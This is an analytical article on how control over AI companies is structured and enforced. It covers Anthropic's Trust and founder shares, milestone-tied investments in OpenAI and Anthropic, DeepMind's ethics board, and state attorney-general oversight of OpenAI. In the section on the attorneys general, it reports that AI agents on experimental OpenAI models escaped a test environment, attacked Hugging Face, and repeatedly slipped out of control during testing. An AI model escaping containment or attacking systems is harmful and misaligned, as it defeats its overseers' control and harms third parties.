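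The same rule can also be seen as a limit on the founders, who cannot remove the Trust unless the staff agree. Its strength depends on how independent the staff are. Employees know more about the company's models than almost any outside investor, and some joined because of its stated mission. But most also own stock or options, and the Trust's directors supervise their managers. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the employees helped bring him back. Anthropic's executives also decide whom to hire, and employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so the voters are mostly people who have chosen to work for the founders and stay.

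Before the listing, critics saw outside investors as the main threat to the Trust (for example, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). Public investors now have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot win a vote unless the founders support them or are deadlocked. The Trust is now safer from those investors but more exposed to the managers its directors are supposed to oversee.

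### What ends the founders' share

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

A founder can leave the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan. Resignations and deaths are easy to establish, as are sales once the document sets a limit. That limit seems generous. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If the minimum is 2 percent of a founder's present holding, that is about 4.8 million shares, worth some $400 million at the offering price. A founder could therefore carry out the pledge to charity and stay in the LLC, but would be removed after selling almost all their shares.

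"Cause" is the ground for removal that requires someone to decide whether it has been met, and press accounts do not identify who that is. If the other founders decide, four of them could expel the remaining three and keep the share in effect, since four is more than the minimum. If the board decides, the Trust's directors could end the founders' majority by removing five of them. A court would be slower but would have less stake in the result. The founder agreement, Exhibit 99.2, is the place to check, and a drafter should settle who decides before debating the number of founders.

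The two reports differ on who counts towards that number. Lichtenberg counts the seven founders. Reuters, describing the earlier draft, wrote that the share would start to sunset, beginning a transition period, when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remained. The transition period may be the 90 days, but the mention of successors matters more. If departing founders can be replaced, the share need never end, and Founder LLC becomes a second body that chooses its own members, like the Trust but with managers in it. Otherwise, the founders' majority will end within their lifetimes. Anthropic may have changed the wording between the draft and the October filing.

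The 90-day waiting period gives stockholders and the board time to prepare for a change of control. Without it, if two founders died in the same accident, control of a $1.5 trillion company could change that afternoon. But the remaining founders could also use the 90 days to vote for something they expected the next majority to reject, such as electing three new directors. To prevent this, a drafter could have the Class F votes follow the Class A votes during the waiting period. The founders' company already has a rule for doing so.

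### The staggered board and the end of Class T

While the founders hold a majority of the general vote, nobody else can gain one by buying shares on the stock market, but that becomes possible once the founders' majority ends. Anthropic has planned for this with another trigger, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from the day after the filing. When the Class F stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, so stockholders will elect only about a third of the directors each year.

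On a board of seven, the groups would probably have three, two and two members. If a hostile buyer acquired most of the Class A stock after the founders had gone, it could take all three general seats at one meeting under annual elections. If those seats were in different groups, it would need three meetings over about two years. In either case, the buyer would not control the board, because the Trust would elect the other four directors.

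The staggered terms therefore add little protection while the Trust works. They become important if the Trust's stock has also ended and stockholders elect the whole board. A buyer would then need two annual meetings, about a year apart, to win a majority of the seven seats. That might give the directors time to find another buyer or a government time to object.

Staggered terms could limit the Trust's power to remove directors. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A trustee who thought a director had become too close to management might have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end. The certificate can set a different rule, and the Trust needs one because its power to remove directors is much of the reason they listen to it.

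The filing also covers the loss of the Class T stock. Anthropic writes that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But that person would choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

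If Class T ended altogether, its seats would most likely go to the general vote. The order in which the two special shares end would then determine who controls the board.

| | Class F exists | Class F has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Class T exists** | The Trust elects four directors and the founders three | The Trust elects four and Class A holders three, with staggered terms |
| **Class T has ended** | The founders elect all seven | Class A holders elect all seven, with staggered terms |

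In the lower left box, the founders would go from three directors to seven, so they have a reason to want the Trust gone. That is a strong argument for requiring them to get someone else's consent. A drafter could remove most of that incentive by providing that the founders' share ends whenever the Trust's does, or that an outside body takes over the Trust's seats.

### The argument over the structure

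Anthropic's main reason for the founders' share is continuity. It describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had already reported that the company wanted to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic warns in the filing that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. As evidence that it gives up commercial opportunities, it cites its choice not to develop image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

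Anthropic made that choice before the founders had their special share, so the company did not need one to turn down a product. The company could answer that public stockholders will be less patient than the private investors it had chosen.

For years, large investors have objected, with little success, that unequal voting rights prevent stockholders from replacing managers who perform badly. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns count against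 the claim that such structures cost investors money, but they are not evidence about safety. They may also partly reflect which companies adopt these structures, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

Staggered boards have become less popular over the same period. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes it easier for stockholders to influence pay and strategy. Anthropic has long warned about AI falling into authoritarian hands, so it would presumably argue that it has more to fear from a takeover than most companies do. That is a better reason than most companies have, but it depends on the directors being better custodians than whoever might replace them.

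A less noticed objection is that Anthropic has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need that committee to be independent. The Trust exists partly to make the board independent of management, yet its power allows a senior manager to help run the board's nominations. The trustees can still choose their own four directors, so the damage may be small, but Anthropic could have declined the exemption.

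In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) described a paper in which Fried, of Harvard Law School, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could use a "kill switch" to terminate the Trust. Stein-Perlman considered this power the structure's main weakness. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rule, neither should be satisfied, because the power has passed to founders and employees. They are less likely than outside investors to terminate the Trust over the company's financial losses, and more likely to do so because the trustees have challenged the managers.

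Popular AI accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it lets a few people's judgment shape the technology for years. The usual reply is that control by seven people is safer than control by one. Reuters contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Musk holds the power, and a founder at Anthropic needs three colleagues to win a vote. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so they are unlikely to disagree often, and the Trust's four directors are the more important check.

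Mowshowitz doubts that check too, since he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. An optimistic reader could attribute this to the lawyers, who write such documents to limit the company's liability and sell shares. The founders might act more boldly on safety than the filing suggests, and they would have the votes to do so.

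Votes protect the founders from only some shareholder pressure. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI, and it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The record offering raised about a tenth of that. Class A holders cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which would matter to a company with such large spending commitments.

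## Tying investment instalments and equity to milestones

An investor without votes can also influence a company by promising money and paying it only when the company reaches a milestone. The company's managers then have a reason to avoid decisions that would delay the milestone. Some milestones release shares instead of money, and the shares may carry votes. In most of the AI cases, few or no votes are at stake. The main exception is SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and has promised Musk shares with ten votes each.

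| Agreement | Trigger | Certifier | What it releases | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | A redacted event, or a stock-market listing | OpenAI gives notice; the rest is redacted | $35 billion | Probably, on a small stake | Outstanding at the end of March 2026, after a first payment of $15 billion |
| Google's funding of Anthropic | Revenue targets (redacted) | Not reported | $30 billion | None | In place in October 2026 |
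| Amazon's funding of Anthropic | Computing capacity (redacted) | Not reported | Up to $20 billion | None | $15 billion left at the end of June 2026 |
| SoftBank's investment in OpenAI | A new corporate structure by the end of 2025 | Not reported | $20 billion | Not reported | OpenAI restructured in October 2025 |
| AMD's warrant for OpenAI | Chip purchases and AMD's share price | Redacted | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Yes, once OpenAI owns the shares | First deliveries due in the second half of 2026 |
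| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | Share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Not announced | More OpenAI shares, number unknown | Not announced | Cannot pay out before 2040 |
| Musk's first SpaceX award | Market value, and a Mars colony of a million people | SpaceX's board | Up to 1 billion shares | Ten per share | No colony |
| Musk's second SpaceX award | Market value, and data centres in orbit | Not reported | About 302 million shares | Ten per share, if Class B | Milestone far off |

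### Amazon's second instalment for OpenAI

When OpenAI announced Amazon's $50 billion investment in February 2026, it said that $15 billion would come first and the other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". A commitment letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), sets out the conditions. Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time before OpenAI lists on a stock market, but two events oblige it to buy them.

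Two events can trigger Amazon's payment. The first is a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition the public copy omits. OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days, and Amazon must pay five business days after receiving notice. The second is a listing, for which Amazon must pay four weeks after OpenAI gives notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later.

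The hidden event may be AGI. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* relays a report by The Information, published two days before the companies signed, that the later money could depend on AGI or a share offering. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for a similar claim. GeekWire doubts it, citing Altman's remark that he no longer makes deals that stop when AGI arrives. But the remark doesn't rule it out, since here AGI would trigger a payment. If the reports are right, the letter reverses the old Microsoft clause, because AGI would oblige an investor to pay.

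OpenAI would then gain $35 billion by announcing that it had reached AGI, and the unredacted text names nobody to verify the claim. If Amazon refused to pay, OpenAI could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the payment. A judge might then have to decide what AGI means, unless the redacted definition gives that decision to someone else.

Amazon's price for 50.9 million OpenAI shares is fixed at $35 billion, or about $688 a share. If the shares rise to $1,000, the stock is worth $50.9 billion, and Amazon will probably buy it without waiting for a milestone. If the shares fall to $400, the stock is worth $20.4 billion, and only a milestone would make Amazon buy it. The milestone therefore matters most when investors have lost confidence in OpenAI, which is also when OpenAI would be most tempted to claim a doubtful one.

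Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion ends on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. The grounds for ending that agreement are not public. Amazon also doesn't have to pay if OpenAI has agreed to sell itself, is in bankruptcy proceedings or has had a "Specified Event", a term whose definition is redacted. On the day it signed the letter, OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire. A dispute over that contract could therefore put the $35 billion at risk, which probably gives Amazon more influence than its shares do.

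Those shares probably carry votes, because the letter distinguishes the Series C stock Amazon is buying from "Series C-NV" stock, where NV presumably means non-voting. But Amazon's full $50 billion buys only about 6 percent of OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion before putting in $110 billion.

### Anthropic's investors: money without votes

Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Both hold non-voting stock and have agreed to limit their stakes, Amazon to 12 percent and Google to 15 percent. Google already held about 14 percent in June, according to Fortune (2026).

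Anthropic (2026) reports that its May 2026 funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts Amazon's total investment at $18 billion by the end of June, with $15 billion left under a $20 billion facility. Google could buy up to $10 billion of non-voting stock at the offering price, which would reduce what it still had to provide under a linked agreement. At $83 a share, $10 billion would buy about 120 million shares, or 0.7 percent of the company.

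A revenue target can influence Anthropic's board even though Google has no vote and may not know what the directors are discussing. Suppose Google owes Anthropic a $10 billion instalment if revenue reaches $60 billion this year, and Anthropic is on course for $62 billion. The directors are considering delaying a new model by two months for more safety testing, which would cost $4 billion in sales. The delay would reduce revenue to $58 billion, so Anthropic would also miss the instalment. It would keep the shares it would have given Google in return, so it wouldn't be $10 billion poorer, but it would have $14 billion less cash to spend on computing.

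This matters less if Anthropic can get the money elsewhere. After its share offering in November, the company can afford to miss an instalment more easily than when it made these agreements, but the pressure would return in a worse market. The agreement could reduce that pressure by extending the deadline for a revenue target by the length of any delay the board approves for safety reasons. Google would probably want to limit these extensions, since the directors could also use them to excuse poor sales.

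Amazon's capacity trigger gives Anthropic less reason to rush a model out, but it may give Amazon some control over the timing. If the capacity has to come from Amazon's own data centres, Amazon can delay its payment by building them more slowly. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, so it could not easily take its business elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Amazon and Google would have considerable influence over Anthropic even if they had paid in full at the start.

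### Money that requires a new structure

Part of SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI depended on changing existing control rights. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

Microsoft could use that deadline to bargain over its consent, but the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could not, because the company its directors were responsible for would lose the $20 billion if they refused to give up a right. They also had less time to find another investor as the deadline approached.

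People disagree about how much OpenAI's nonprofit gave up in the restructuring, which left it with 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The company also made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and presumes that it also lost much of its control.

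OpenAI needed a great deal of money in any case, so SoftBank's condition doesn't prove that this was a bad bargain. But by the time the nonprofit had to approve the final terms, refusing had become very expensive. Anyone who wants to protect a control right should require its holder's consent before the company signs a funding agreement that depends on changing it. Before then, the holder can refuse without costing the company money it has already planned to spend.

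The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares on set terms. OpenAI writes that the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. If the number of shares stays the same, OpenAI's value has to rise from $500 billion to more than $5 trillion. If OpenAI issues 50 percent more shares to raise money or pay staff, its value has to exceed $7.5 trillion, because the test uses the share price.

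OpenAI's summary leaves out the number of additional shares. It also doesn't specify whether the price has to be high enough on one day in 2040, on average over some period, or at any time after that.

A single threshold could also give the Foundation a financial reason not to pause dangerous work. Suppose that in 2040, shortly before the test, OpenAI's share price is 10.5 times its starting level, and the Foundation thinks the company should pause a dangerous project. If pausing cut the price to 9.5 times the starting level, the Foundation's existing shares would lose about a tenth of their value, but its warrant would become worthless. A warrant that released some shares at five times the starting price and more at each step above that would reduce the Foundation's loss from a pause. It would still reward a nonprofit for a rising share price, as the Foundation's 26 percent stake already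 does.

### AMD's warrant in numbers

In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant that rewards it for buying AMD's chips. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first group becomes available after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips, measured by the power they use, and the last after OpenAI or its partners have bought six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the last of them $600. Tom's Hardware calculated that $600 was about three times the share price when the companies announced the deal, and that the full warrant covered almost a tenth of AMD's stock.

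AMD redacted the detailed schedule, so this example uses some invented terms. In it, the shares come in six equal groups of 26.7 million, one for each gigawatt, with price targets of $350, $400, $450, $500, $550 and $600. The example also assumes that AMD has 1.63 billion other shares. By October 2030, when the warrant expires, OpenAI has bought five gigawatts, and AMD's share price has peaked at $520.

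OpenAI has bought enough chips for five groups, but the share price has passed only four targets. OpenAI therefore receives four groups, or 106.7 million shares, provided it also meets the warrant's technical and commercial conditions. At $520 each, the shares are worth $55.5 billion, and OpenAI pays about $1.07 million for them. The other two groups are cancelled when the warrant expires.

OpenAI could also pay by giving up some of the shares. Under the warrant's formula, it would receive X = Y(A − B)/A shares, where Y is the number of shares it is entitled to buy, A is the average market price over the previous five trading days and B is the one-cent purchase price. If A is $520, OpenAI gives up about 2,051 shares and receives 106,664,615.

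OpenAI has no votes at AMD until it exercises the warrant. It would then have about 6.1 percent of the votes in this example, or 8.9 percent if it earns all 160 million shares. Either stake would make AMD's managers pay attention to OpenAI but would not be enough to choose the board. AMD gave Meta a similar warrant in February 2026, so two of its biggest customers could become large shareholders.

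OpenAI can influence both parts of the trigger. It decides how many chips to order, and news of a large order could raise AMD's share price. If the price were $540 shortly before the warrant expired, an announcement that pushed it to $550 would release another $14.7 billion of shares. A test based on the average price over several months would be harder to meet this way than one based on a single day's close. The formula for paying in shares uses a five-day average, but the price targets may use a different measure.

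In the warrant, AMD promises not to avoid the terms by amending its charter, merging, moving assets or taking any other voluntary action. A similar clause would be useful in other control provisions because it covers indirect ways of weakening a right, such as the 61 percent rule that Anthropic added to its certificate.

### Musk's voting shares at SpaceX

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion restricted Class B shares in 15 equal groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Each group has its own market-value target, and the highest is $7.5 trillion. No shares vest, or become permanently his, until SpaceX has established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. *Elon Musk’s Moonshot SpaceX Pay Hinges on Mars City Development* (2026) quotes the company's filing as requiring both milestones for any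 group to vest.

The same article describes a second award of about 302 million shares, which depends on SpaceX's market value and on orbital data centres delivering "100 terawatts of compute a year". A terawatt measures power at a given moment, so this could mean that SpaceX must have 100 terawatts running or that it must add that much every year. These targets would be vastly different, and the full award agreement is the place to check which one applies.

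Class B shares carry ten votes each, so the first award represents 10 billion votes. This makes the award the closest of these cases to a direct control right, but it would change little at SpaceX because Musk already has control. He had 85.1 percent of the votes before the company's June offering and expected to keep more than half afterwards, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). Fortune (2026) puts his existing stake at roughly 5 billion shares. If all of those shares were Class B and other stockholders had 12 billion votes, the award would raise his share of the vote from 81 to 83 percent. Its main effect on control would be to let him sell more of his existing shares without losing his majority.

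The same kind of award could change who controls another company. If a founder had 45 of 100 votes and received 15 more when the company reached a milestone, the founder would have 60 of 115, or 52 percent. The drafter would need to decide whether the founder can vote the shares before they vest, as holders of restricted stock often can. If so, the founder would gain the majority on the day of the grant and keep it only if the company reached the milestone.

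SpaceX's board certifies whether the company has met the Mars milestone, and Musk must still work there at the time, according to The Executive Brief's *SpaceX grants Elon Musk 1 billion shares*. The directors would have to decide what makes a colony permanent and who counts as an inhabitant, whereas anyone can check a market value. Musk chairs that board and has enough votes to replace most or all of its members. If a milestone gives a founder more votes, an outside engineering firm would be a safer certifier, provided the other stockholders choose it and it has the right to inspect the company's records.

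## Making sure someone can enforce the promise

A control right is worth little if nobody can go to court when the other side ignores it. Someone needs standing (the legal right to sue) and a reason to sue. In a commercial contract, both sides usually have standing and a lot of money at stake. Promises made for the public's benefit often have nobody with both standing and a reason to sue, as was the case with two early promises about AGI.

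### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own authority and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Futurism, drawing on the same profile, adds that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, not Google. The agreement's text is not public, and the account of it relies on an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

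In 2019, OpenAI kept AGI from a business partner. If the account is right, DeepMind's founders got more, because they kept it from the company that was about to buy DeepMind.

Google's ownership of DeepMind also made the agreement hard to enforce. A company's directors decide whether it sues, and an owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. If the two companies were the only signatories, DeepMind could sue Google only as long as Google allowed it. The founders could have sued if they had signed in their own names, or if the contract had given them that right, but they would have been suing their employer.

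DeepMind's leaders seem to have wanted more independence than the agreement alone gave them. They negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported that May. They may, however, have been asking for much more than control of AGI. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. DeepMind's leaders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. A founder in that position could insist that an outside charity also have the right to sue, with money set aside for its legal costs, since the buyer cannot dismiss a charity.

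### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and, if the rival was "value-aligned", to "start assisting" it on terms to be settled in "case-by-case agreements". The typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The Charter is not a contract, so a rival would struggle to sue over it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a project is value-aligned and what counts as assisting. Suppose a rival puts its chance of building AGI within two years at 60 percent and OpenAI puts it at 40 percent. The Charter names nobody to settle the disagreement. Even if OpenAI accepted the higher figure, it could lend the rival two engineers and call that assistance. The rival could enforce a signed agreement, but OpenAI would have to agree to one.

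*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, lists five principles (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) and does not repeat the promise. It neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws anything in it, although Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but companies can do that and still compete. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. They have probably replaced the promise in practice, even though OpenAI did not formally repeal it in April.

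The Charter does have some legal backing, because two attorneys general set terms when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

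An attorney general could argue that OpenAI must therefore still be willing to assist a rival. OpenAI would reply that California requires it only to publish the document, and that the promise always depended on later agreements. OpenAI has the better argument, unless a project clearly met the condition and OpenAI refused even to talk to the project.

### Who can sue over the other promises

| Who can sue | What they can demand | What they had done by early December 2026 |
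|---|---|---|
| A contract partner, such as Microsoft | Performance of the contract, or money for a breach | Microsoft reportedly considered suing OpenAI but did not |
| Anthropic and its large, long-standing stockholders | That the Trust's trustees follow the trust agreement | No known suit |
| The Trust, as a stockholder | The board seats it has filled | No known suit |
| Delaware's attorney general | That OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission | Served a subpoena on OpenAI |
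| California's attorney general | That OpenAI keep the 2025 terms | Served subpoenas, then sued under other laws |

A contract partner usually watches the other side closely, but it enforces the contract for its own benefit. It can also give up any term if it gets enough in return, as happened with the AGI clause.

The stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement can sue only over the trustees' conduct. If Anthropic broke its promises to the Trust, the trustees would have to sue as holders of the Class T share. Delaware law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who has been validly elected to a board. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the Trust had chosen, the court could declare that the person was already a director. Morley and colleagues added an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, to keep disputes over the trust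 itself in Delaware.

Anthropic's listing also made it cheaper for other stockholders to sue over the company's public purpose. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders who own at least 2 percent of a listed public benefit corporation's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which a medium-sized charity could afford. Winning would be much harder, because a director who has no conflict of interest and makes an informed decision is protected as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved it.

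### The attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Each agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring in exchange for commitments from OpenAI, most of which concern the rights of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

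The Foundation holds the company's Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting class of the same name. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new stock with voting rights on directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.

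On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's Trust, which elects only a majority of the board and has no committee that can halt a release. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the terms. To sue the company, the Foundation would need votes from directors who help to run it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

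To reduce this overlap, the terms required that within a year at least one director besides the safety committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, joined in September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, and the *Report Card* concludes that his appointment met the requirement. There is some doubt because California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone already on the board when OpenAI signed. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not serve on both boards. California probably meant the same, but its wording shows that even a date trigger can be ambiguous.

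The California attorney general's main protection is advance notice. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that takes away its right to appoint directors. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. This notice is far more useful than the five days' notice Anthropic's Trust gets before a large transfer of votes. But the attorney general has no veto and would have to persuade a San Francisco court to stop the transaction.

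The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N stock, which its board can decide to give up. The list of events that require notice does not mention giving up the stock. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, but a drafter should add it to the list by name.

OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, so the public's protection depends on what the attorney general will accept. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about the agreement or want a different one. Harvard's Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms because its structure was making a share offering difficult.

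### How the attorneys general have used their powers

Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that the two offices planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter after the restructuring. Their first known confrontation with the company followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

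California served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 2 November, Baker reported that Delaware had served one too (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Two weeks later, California sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

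The suit does not appear to test the 2025 terms. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state can use even against a company that never promised it anything. These laws let the state seek both penalties and an order to change OpenAI's conduct. An order would be the better remedy against the Foundation, which would have to pay any penalty with charitable money.

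California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with already public material. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If they are true, the attorney general did not learn enough from the regular meetings and "timely information" promised in the 2025 terms. A right to inspect specified types of records within a fixed number of days would have been easier to enforce.

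Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act but can't make one do it, and an attorney general has many other companies to supervise. Russell reports in The Sacramento Bee that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of AI, asked California to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The coalition called the contract self-dealing. According to the *Report Card*, the contract was worth $20 billion, and Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director owned shares in Cerebras.

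### When one side controls whether the milestone is reached

Even a party with a clear right to sue has a problem if the other side can prevent the milestone from being reached. Delaware courts often see this problem with milestone payments like those Bristol-Myers Squibb promised Padlock's owners. A buyer that has taken over the product can save money by neglecting it. Sellers usually protect themselves by requiring the buyer to use "commercially reasonable efforts".

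Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in April 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for meeting regulatory milestones. The robots met none of them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026). In September 2024, the Court of Chancery awarded the former owners more than $1 billion, finding that Johnson & Johnson had breached its duty to use reasonable efforts and had induced the sale by fraud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the court compared Johnson & Johnson's conduct with how the company had treated its own robot, Velys.

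Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of this in January 2026, although the contract also gave the buyer discretion over its approach, as Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* explains. It reversed the finding on the first milestone, which accounted for about $300 million of the damages, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues. The contract tied that milestone to one type of regulatory clearance, and the regulator later required another. The lower court had filled the gap with the implied covenant of good faith, which covers situations the parties could not have anticipated, but the Supreme Court declined to apply it here. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won it.

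Alexion, a drug company, bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, plus $800 million spread over eight milestones. It agreed to make reasonable efforts to reach them for seven years, judged by what a similar company would do, but ended the drug programme instead, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. In 2024 the court found that this breached the agreement and that Alexion had also failed to pay for a milestone already reached. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025) reports that the court awarded more than $180 million in June 2025 for the breach of the efforts duty. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

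A duty to try to reach a milestone does not guarantee that it will be reached, and buyers sometimes win in court. In 2010 the drug company Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics and promised to pay up to $400 million more if milestones were reached. The Court of Chancery held in 2024 that Cephalon had made the efforts it promised, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions*.

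A drafter cannot copy the efforts clause unchanged into an AGI provision. A duty to make reasonable efforts to reach AGI would push the developer to hurry, which would undermine a provision meant to protect the public. The provision should instead require the developer to test its systems at set intervals, send the results to the certifier and not delay a finding. It should state these duties in full because, as the Auris ruling shows, a court may not add a duty the parties could have included themselves.

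Alexion's standard would also be weak in this setting. Only a handful of companies resemble OpenAI or Anthropic, and they compete with one another. If none of them tested for AGI, a developer that also skipped testing would be acting as a similar company would.

### Damages and control

The sums awarded in these cases suggest that Delaware courts take milestone promises seriously. But the awards were for missed payments, and the courts did not order anyone to hand over control of a company or a technology.

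In the Alexion case, the Delaware Court of Chancery weighted each milestone by its probability. If the former owners had a 30 percent chance of receiving $200 million, for example, they would get $60 million. If a trust had a 30 percent chance of gaining a board majority, a court could not award it 30 percent of one, and money would be poor compensation for trustees with no financial interest in the company.

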